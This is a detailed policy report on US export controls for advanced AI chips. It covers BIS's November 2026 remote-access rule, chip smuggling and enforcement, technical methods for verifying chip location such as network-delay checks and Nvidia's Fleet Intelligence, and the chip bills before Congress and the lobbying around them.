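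The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. Suppose a Thai company buys 1,000 H100s to serve local businesses and later decides to rent them all to a Chinese laboratory. It must get a licence first, and so must any later owner of the chips, even one that had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", which matter most to operators that want to buy more American chips.

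The rule has some large loopholes. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat. Companies like ByteDance and Alibaba run very large recommender systems, and the same chips can train a language model. An operator could not tell the two uses apart without knowing what its tenant is running.

BIS will decide applications case by case, so a future administration could approve many rentals without changing the rule. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Chips in those data centres never leave the country, so section 744.24 does not apply. Congress has considered legislation to close that gap.

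### Licences for five more countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for any advanced chips it buys, while Microsoft does not need one for its own data centre in Malaysia. But the restriction on remote access would still apply if Microsoft wanted to rent more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) there to a Chinese company.

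The five-country requirement is a response to smuggling. Under the earlier rules, a front company in Malaysia could order thousands of chips without BIS seeing an application. Now BIS can ask what the buyer plans to do with the chips before they ship. Smugglers may move to other countries, since they have a strong financial reason to. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

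A BIS rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made at foreign factories, which is another way to get chips besides smuggling and renting. It gives them fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. CNAS reported in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation over its role in making chips for Huawei.

### Objections and early effects

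CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment. Morrison Foerster expects important disputes over the TPP limit and the method of adding up linked data centres. An operator with several sites may have to separate the computers serving Chinese customers from the rest to stay under the limit.

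The law firm also objects to BIS's claims about the legal status of older rentals, calling them "significant but contestable". If BIS now treats those rentals as violations, operators have a good argument in response, because BIS had said in its own opinions that providing computing power was not subject to the regulations.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis support some restrictions, but warned shortly before the rule that badly designed ones would harm American interests and that politicians were not thinking through the consequences. The five-country requirement should stop some smuggling, but it also delays honest companies in Singapore and Brazil that have no Chinese customers, and it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

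Companies and banks reacted within about two weeks, according to reports that Nanos and colleagues collected. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. If these reports are accurate, the rule began to reduce the supply of rented chips well before the February deadline, because companies and lenders were unwilling to rely on getting licences.

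### Can BIS enforce the rules?

BIS had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it to $313 million. The servers in the Super Micro indictment alone were worth 13 times the $191 million budget. CNAS found that the bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though the controls on Russia after 2022 and the new rules on AI chips had added to its work. It estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with about $55 million a year for all of BIS's export enforcement.

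Under the November rule, BIS must also process applications for five more countries and find out which data centres around the world serve Chinese companies. Remote customers are harder to check than shipments, because the customer may be a shell company and the chips may be where the licence says they should be. By late 2026, the Megaspeed investigation had been open for about two years without public charges, even though it concerned only one company, which American and Singaporean officials had already identified.

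CNAS recommended that BIS require companies to notify it whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner. Officials could then compare the records and look for buyers with far more chips than their data centres can hold, as prosecutors say the company in the Super Micro case had. CNAS also argued that a larger budget would probably pay for itself, because several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. But BIS can collect such penalties only from companies with money and a reason to stay in business, such as established server makers and cloud providers, because a shell company can close instead of paying.

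## Can regulators verify where a chip is?

Location verification means checking that an exported chip is still where its owner says it is. BIS does little of this today. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the bureau had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Existing methods can confirm the rough location of a working chip if its owner lets it respond. They can't locate a chip that is kept offline or identify who is using a chip.

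In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares the main methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and network-delay checks met all four criteria. A delay check estimates a chip's location from how long signals take to travel between it and trusted servers.

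### Statements, inventories and inspections

The simplest method is a company attestation, a signed statement that the chips are at the approved site. It costs almost nothing, and a false statement can help prosecutors later. But a smuggler will sign a false statement, and an honest seller may not know where a reseller sent the chips.

An inventory lists each chip by serial number and site. BIS could check it against sales records, but the comparison is only as reliable as the entries. CSET judged that inventory software, like inspections by video or by post, was not secure enough. In each case the person being checked controls too much of the evidence, such as what the camera shows or which chips go into the parcel.

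An inspector who visits the site can count the machines, though smugglers have defeated such visits by copying serial numbers onto other servers. If the chips have built-in cryptographic identities, the inspector can request a signed reply from each chip, which a copied label can't produce. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the draft bill in Congress allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but this is a practical point, and the Megaspeed case shows that it can be hard to establish where chips are even after several visits.

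American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. These devices can expose a smuggling route, but they track only the box or server they are hidden in, and anyone who finds one can remove it. They are useful for investigating particular suspects but wouldn't work as a permanent check on millions of chips.

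### Why satellite positioning works badly

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals. These are weak and often don't reach the inside of a data centre, so the owner would have to connect the chip to an antenna outside. The owner could then feed false signals into the antenna cable.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded that delay checks were more promising than GPS. They are much less precise but harder to fake. CSET found that neither GPS nor estimating a chip's location from the networks it connects to was secure enough.

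### How a delay check works

A delay check needs trusted "landmark" servers in known places and a chip that can prove its identity. Recent data-centre chips contain a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a particular chip signed a message, but can't forge the signature. The check then goes like this:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number, the "challenge", and starts a clock.
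2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The random number prevents the owner from recording replies in advance. The conversion relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so:

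maximum distance = (200 × 10) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, so they can't make a chip more than 1,000 km away appear closer. The main exception is a fast radio link, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. If the owner might have built one, the safe limit is 1,500 km.

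If the landmark server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out the chip being in China. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, and a signal through fibre would need at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip.

A regulator can learn much less from a slow reply than from a fast one. A chip that takes 60 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore could be anywhere within 6,000 km, including Beijing and Singapore itself. The reply may be slow because the connection is congested or because the owner added a delay on purpose. Delay can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A check can clear an honest owner who has a landmark server nearby, but it can prove that a chip is in China only if a trusted server is close enough to get a fast reply.

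Regulators can narrow the area by using several landmark servers and finding where the circles around them overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how indirect routes and congestion complicate this. Some systems also estimate the chip's most likely position from the delays that are typical over a given distance. This estimate is more precise but easier to manipulate, because an owner can delay replies to different servers by different amounts. The maximum distances remain valid despite these added delays.

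### Copied keys and silent chips

A smuggler might put an ordinary computer beside the landmark server in Singapore and have it respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. This fails if the chip's signing key is secret, because the computer can't sign the random number itself. It has to forward the number to Shenzhen, and the reply arrives too late.

But someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. The computer in Singapore could then sign for the missing chip and answer quickly. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. They have not shown that the method works as well across hundreds of thousands of chips, where many more could resemble one another.

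Another defence is to put the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that handles the location check. The chip could destroy itself if someone tried to extract the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers such devices as a way to check compliance with an AI treaty, estimates that they would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

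The owner can also refuse to take part. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that anyone with physical control of a machine can cut its power or decline to run the check. A chip that doesn't report may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a data centre that stays offline for good security reasons. Missing reports are more informative if BIS knows who bought each chip. If 5,000 chips from the same order never report, BIS has good reason to send an inspector. For this reason, IAPS recommended combining delay checks with a central registry of chips.

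### How accurate are the checks, and what do they cost?

Published figures for location accuracy vary widely. CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund (the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety) and the Foundation for American Innovation, which support mandatory tracking, give more modest figures in *The Chip Security Act*. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports measurements on two Nvidia chips, an old V100 and a newer B200.

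| Figure | Distance |
|---|---|
| CSET, best case | 32 km (20 miles) |
| Test on one B200 | 44 km |
| CAIS Action Fund, approximate accuracy | 80 km (50 miles) |
| Foundation for American Innovation, median | 97 km (60 miles) |
| Test on one V100 | 270 km |

The test on the V100 used 167 landmark servers and rejected all 11 decoys. It was less precise than the B200 test because the nearest reliable server was farther away. These chips were rented and didn't offer the built-in identity check, so the test combined network timing with hardware fingerprints. The result is useful evidence that the method can work on older hardware, but two chips are a very small sample.

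All of these figures are good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but errors of this size could be a problem near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so an error of 270 km could place a chip there in the wrong country. The Foundation for American Innovation expects near-perfect identification of countries from a median error of 60 miles, but half of the errors would be larger than that. BIS would need more landmark servers near sensitive borders.

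Even at its most precise, a delay check cannot tell two neighbouring data centres apart, so a buyer could move chips from an approved site to an unapproved one across town undetected. A Chinese company can also rent a chip that never leaves its approved site. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore, which might run services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by someone with ties to China. Location checks can therefore help with smuggling but do almost nothing to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

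The technical side of location verification is cheap. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its plan needed "several dozen" landmark servers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). CSET gives a wider range of 39 to 500 servers. Even if the system cost several times IAPS's estimate, it would be a small part of BIS's budget.

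CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of delay checks with that of inspections. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the checks did. This result is strong if the scenarios cover real conditions, but nobody knows how many smugglers would learn to defeat the checks, and Feldgoise said it was unknowable how much smuggling the checks would deter. CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. BIS would still have to pay for those visits, which may cost far more than the servers.

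*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), an IAPS report co-written by Bruna Avellar, describes how BIS could start verifying chip locations. Chipmakers would update the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions, so that the chip could respond to landmark servers. BIS would then periodically ask exporters or owners to run a check. The report covers only methods judged feasible within about a year.

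### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does some of this. In December 2025 it announced what it described as an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence. A data-centre operator installs a small program that sends data on each chip's power use, temperature, workload and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the program can't change the operator's settings. Its code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

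The software also checks the chip's integrity once a day, or whenever the operator asks. The chip signs a set of measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but not where the chip is. To locate the chip, the software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, which summarises a Reuters report.

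On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia would also continue to visit sites itself. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies there to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the wider requirement, no list of the chips it covers and no penalty for refusing.

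Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The requirement should increase that number, but it applies to neoclouds, and some smugglers instead use shell companies that buy small lots from resellers. A front company could also install the software on half its chips and ship the other half to China. Nvidia or BIS would notice only by comparing the number of chips reporting with the number sold.

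The tool is therefore most useful to customers who want to prove they are honest. Many now have a reason to, because the November rule requires a licence for chips going to five countries. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia reseller with a base in Malaysia, said the new rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed proper screening. But he said his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped them get approval.

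### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, recalled that when technical safeguards came up in private conversation, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

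Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview that Foster gave to MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster said the company never put anything in writing. He has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, so his account would be weak evidence on its own. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports it, because the company would be unlikely to make customers use software to verify location if it thought the task was impossible.

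The industry association's doubts are more reasonable if "feasible" means reliable for every controlled chip, including chips whose owners are trying to cheat. No published test has come close to showing this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly rates software-based delay checks as possible in the near term but says that hardware with strong protection against tampering needs more research. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticises the bill, accepts that a worldwide tracking network is feasible but objects that it could make chips less secure.

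### Security and privacy

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that giving a chip's trusted execution environment a new network connection would also give attackers a new way in. This protected area keeps a customer's data safe even if someone has taken over the rest of the computer, and it holds the keys that a location check would use. Attackers could also target the landmark servers by flooding them with traffic or manipulating delays.

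CSET considered putting the signing function in ordinary software, firmware or new hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure. New hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise, and R Street calls it the least bad option.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that a back door is hidden, undocumented access to a system, whereas a location check would be public and wouldn't require new hardware. This answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about security, since well-documented software also has bugs. Nvidia's newest chips already send signed evidence to remote servers so that customers can check that nobody has tampered with them, so R Street goes too far when it argues that a network path would defeat the purpose of the protected area altogether. A location check could use a similarly narrow function that signs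 a random number and accepts no other commands. The added risk would depend on how well the chipmaker wrote and tested it.

Privacy is easier to protect, because a delay check reveals a chip's identity, its rough location and that it is switched on, but doesn't need to collect any information about what the chip is doing. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily customers use their chips, which a competitor might find valuable. Regulators who want only location data don't have to ask for the rest.

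### Lost sales and Chinese suspicion

Foreign buyers may dislike American chips that report their location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. China's internet regulator raised the issue in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia answered publicly that its chips had "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

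Supporters reply that tracking could increase exports overall. CAIS Action Fund argues that without tracking, BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warns that blanket restrictions on every suspected smuggling route weaken American companies. This argument has become more persuasive since November 2026, because a buyer in Malaysia now needs a licence anyway and may prefer tracking to a refusal. But it depends on BIS approving more exports in return, which the bureau has not promised.

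The objection matters less for sales to China, which Beijing was already restricting, than for sales to places like the Gulf or India. Buyers there might object, but for now they have few alternatives.

### Chips already in use

Older chips are a serious gap in location verification. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it offers signed identity checks only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Hopper chips have secure areas that could support location checks, so the gap exists partly because Nvidia hasn't provided the software. Even if Nvidia provided it, a smuggler with H100s in China would have no reason to install it.

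A tracking requirement would therefore do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved already, but its value would grow as new models replaced old ones. According to Faisal, Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. If smuggling continues, a requirement that starts with the next generation of chips would still cover the most powerful ones.

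### Tracking without remote disabling

A location check gives BIS information, and officials still have to decide what to do with it. Remote disabling would let someone stop a chip from working, while geofencing would make the chip automatically limit its own operation in a forbidden place. The Chip Security Act, as quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, says it may not be read as requiring either one. Fleet Intelligence can't disable chips, so Nvidia couldn't use it to switch off chips it found in China, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

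Foster wants to go further, with a bill he plans to introduce in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect. This would deal with the silent chips that delay checks can't find, because a chip that didn't verify its licence would be much less useful to a smuggler. It would also make the security objections far more serious. Someone who broke into a tracking system might learn or falsify the chips' locations, but someone who took over a licensing system might be able to shut down data centres around the world.

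## What would the bills in Congress change?

Since 2022, BIS has tightened and loosened the chip controls on its own authority, and Congress has often learned the details afterwards. Five bills would write parts of the policy into law, so an administration could no longer change those parts alone. Congress had not enacted any of them by 4 December 2026, but its leaders had agreed to include three in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

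### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren submitted the GAIN AI Act in September 2025 as an amendment to that year's defence bill. Their text, in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips meant for China or another arms-embargoed country. A seller would have had to:

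1. publish the price, quantity and other terms of the planned sale where American buyers could see them
2. wait at least 15 business days for American buyers to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms
3. serve those buyers first
4. certify that no American requests for the same chip or a comparable one were outstanding, that the export would not cause a backlog or use up production capacity, and that foreign buyers were not getting better terms.

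BIS would have had to refuse any application without the certificate, and nobody would have had the power to waive that requirement. BIS would have had 90 days to write detailed rules and plan an online portal for the offers.

Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 10,000 H20s to Alibaba, and an American start-up asked for 2,000 of them at the same price. The start-up would get its 2,000, and Nvidia could apply to export the other 8,000. But if another American customer was still waiting for H20s, or for a comparable chip, Nvidia could not export any. Banks and Warren wrote that American buyers were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips. During such a shortage, a broad reading of "comparable" would have turned the priority rule into an export ban.

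The bill covered chips at or above the threshold for BIS's lower tier, and any chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The bandwidth criterion would have covered the H20, which falls just short of the lower tier. The definition left out BIS's exemption for weaker chips that are not meant for data centres, so it might have covered some gaming cards. Nvidia objected at the time that the bill would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips, and said the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones.

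First refusal would also have applied to sales in any country that US intelligence believed was hosting, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Djibouti, which has Chinese and American naval bases, could have qualified. The bill would also have required an ordinary licence for exports to every country outside three BIS lists of partners, which would have restored part of the AI diffusion rule without its country caps.

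In October 2025, the Senate passed its defence bill, which included GAIN AI. The House and Senate then had to agree on a single text. A provision that only one chamber has passed is easy to remove at that stage, because leaders negotiate in private and members then vote on the whole package. Khawam reports that the measure was removed after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. BIS's January 2026 rule includes a milder version of the idea. Sellers must certify that exports to China will not delay American orders, but they do not have to offer the chips to American buyers first.

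### The AI OVERWATCH Act: a ban and a waiting period

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act after the administration agreed to sell H200s to China. The version that his committee approved on 21 January 2026 divides chips into two tiers. BIS would have to refuse licences for the upper tier, with no exceptions or waivers. For the lower tier, it could still approve sales but would have to notify Congress first. Khawam explains how the thresholds would apply to particular chips:

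| Chip | Treatment if bound for China |
|---|---|
| H20 | Probably below the processing thresholds, but its memory bandwidth might bring it into the lower tier |
| H200 and AMD's MI325X | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| New chips that reach the lower tier's processing thresholds, first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Refusal |
| Blackwell chips such as the B200 | Refusal |

The rule for new chips targets Nvidia's practice of designing products that fall just under the limits. Nvidia could keep selling the H200 under licence but could not replace it with a newer chip of similar power made for China.

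Congress would have at least 30 days to respond to a notice, or 60 during its summer recess. It could stop the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

The bill copies this procedure from the law on arms sales, whose record suggests that Congress would almost never block a chip sale outright. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales in 50 years, none of which stopped a sale. But Congress also influences arms sales informally. The State Department tells the relevant committees about a planned sale before the official notice, and it usually waits if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. Congress would have similar influence over chip sales only if the Commerce Department adopted a similar custom, which the formal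 procedure does not guarantee.

Even without such a custom, Congress would learn of sales in time to debate them. The public didn't learn who the H200 buyers were until Mast released BIS's records in November 2026. Under the bill, Mast's committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have heard about each licence at least a month before BIS could grant it.

The January version went further and would have cancelled existing licences for covered chips. It would also have stopped BIS from issuing new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI, and fixed the thresholds for at least 24 months after that. This would keep an administration from quietly raising the thresholds, but would make it harder for BIS to respond when a company finds a way around the definition. BIS could still refuse licences for weaker chips under its existing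 powers, so the loss of flexibility would matter mostly to an administration that wants to allow more sales.

The bill would let American cloud companies that met security and ownership standards put chips in countries outside the restricted list without certain licences, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. This would partly replace the diffusion rule's "universal" operator status.

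Senators negotiated the ban on the strongest chips down from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished in July. If the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026, an 18-month ban could lapse in late June 2028, almost seven months before his term ends. An administration that still wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China would then need only BIS's approval and the 30-day wait.

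Opponents of the bill have a weak legal argument when they call it an attack on the president's control of foreign affairs, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade and BIS's authority over exports comes from an act of Congress. The defence bill for fiscal 1999 is also a close precedent for overruling an administration on technology exports. In that bill, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as military goods and moved control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

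### The Chip Security Act: proof that chips have not moved

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Foster was among the Democrats who supported the House version. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning some reliable way to check whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower and looser version in March 2026. Rehman compares the two:

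| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

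If the March version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. Several generations of chips would have been exported by then. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible but unproven; the Semiconductor Industry Association did oppose the bill in March.

Commerce would also choose the mechanism. A delay check would qualify, but so would periodic audits or inventories, which are easier to cheat. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. That wording addresses the industry's complaint about unproven technology, but it would also let an unenthusiastic Commerce Department do very little without seeking a waiver.

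The reporting rule may be the most useful part. Someone would have to tell BIS if a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. At present, no one has to tell the US government when a chip in Malaysia stops responding. Commerce could also keep a central record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that this should be compulsory, and BIS would need such a record to make good use of the reports.

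### The Remote Access Security Act: renting

The Remote Access Security Act would authorise the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). BIS's November 2026 rule has since restricted such rentals without the act, but only indirectly, by controlling which data centres can receive chips.

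A law would give the restriction a firmer legal basis. A data-centre operator could challenge BIS's reading of its existing powers, but would have much less to argue about if Congress had expressly granted the power. A future administration could also withdraw the November rule as easily as this one issued it. If the law only permits Commerce to act, a future administration could still choose not to.

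Senators did not select the bill as one of the three for the defence bill in July, but its subject, remote access, got in through the AI OVERWATCH Act. Faisal reports that the version of the Act agreed in December also covers remote access, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

### The MATCH Act: the machines that make chips

The MATCH Act aims to limit China's ability to make its own chips. A modern chip factory depends on machines from a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill would restrict selling advanced machines to China and servicing them there. It would also give the Dutch, Japanese and other partner governments 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, that period would end in late May 2027.

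Washington has leverage over these governments because many foreign machines contain American technology, which can bring them under US export law. But using that leverage could damage relations with countries whose help the controls depend on. It would also be expensive for ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, though not all of those sales would be affected.

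Servicing was the hardest point in the negotiations. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so ending servicing would gradually reduce what China's existing factories can produce. Lawmakers first proposed to ban servicing of restricted machines. Faisal reports that they settled on requiring American permission instead, so the effect depends on BIS's review policy. If BIS denies requests by default, the requirement will work much like a ban, but if it approves most of them, Chinese factories will keep running much as before.

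The main argument against the other bills is that a ban on American chips would hand China's market to Huawei. Huawei can take over that market only if Chinese factories can make enough chips, which the MATCH Act is meant to prevent. Passing the MATCH Act would therefore strengthen the case for the Blackwell ban.

### How much bipartisan support is there?

The best evidence of bipartisan support is the House's standalone vote on the Remote Access Security Act, which passed 369 to 22. That is 94 percent of those voting, well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

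The AI OVERWATCH Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 to 2, with one member voting present. The full House may support it less strongly, since the committee handles China policy every week. The committee also approved versions of the Chip Security and MATCH Acts. Senators Banks and Warren led the effort to add all three to the defence bill.

Votes on the defence bill itself are much weaker evidence of support for its chip measures. Few senators would reject a whole military budget plan over one amendment, so the Senate's passage of the 2025 bill does not show how many wanted GAIN AI. In July 2026, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the new defence bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to the report republished by Banks's office, even though Warren and other Democrats supported its chip measures.

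Democrats have also found the issue useful against the president. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that in September 2026, as Trump met Xi Jinping, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer held a news conference with Warren and Andy Kim to pressure Trump over his dealings with China. Republicans gain less from opposing their own president, so the support of Banks and Mast is better evidence of conviction.

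### Who has lobbied, and for what?

Nvidia has been the bills' most visible opponent. At the December hearing, Banks told Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat GAIN AI. The figure comes from the bill's sponsor, but Khawam also names Nvidia's lobbying as a cause of the bill's removal. Huang later publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Over two days in January, shortly before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked that bill online. Their posts shared phrases, and two contained the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Several called the bill a Democratic plan, though a Republican had written it and most of its sponsors were Republicans. Some of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Mast blamed Nvidia and its "paid minions". The pattern is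 good evidence that somebody coordinated the posts, but nobody has established who paid for them, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

The technology industry is divided over restrictions, and some American AI laboratories support them. Two conservative groups, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and American Compass, endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act.

The White House backed Nvidia's effort against GAIN AI. In January 2026, David Sacks replied "Correct" to a post calling the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority. But by July, when the three bills were about to be added to the Senate's defence bill, the administration had not taken a public position on them. An administration can often get more by negotiating a bill's text privately than by opposing it publicly, as the fate of GAIN AI showed.

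CSIS has questioned whether built-in controls would preserve trust in American technology abroad. That concern applies directly to the Chip Security Act, but with less force if Commerce accepts inventories or audits, which do not change the chip. On the politics, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war.

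That is probably right, though Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. The greater danger for the chip measures is being removed before the final vote, as GAIN AI was.

China's government also objected. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing itself limits imports of American chips, so its complaint is more convincing about chipmaking machines, which Chinese factories still need and cannot easily replace.

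### From the Senate's draft to the December agreement

In July 2026, senators prepared to add the three bills to the defence bill for fiscal 2027 through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's leaders assemble for the Senate to adopt in one step. Senior senators have usually already agreed to what goes into that package. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

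The Megaspeed affair then changed the politics. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus" in Congress for doing so. His support mattered because the speaker has a large say in what goes into the final defence bill.

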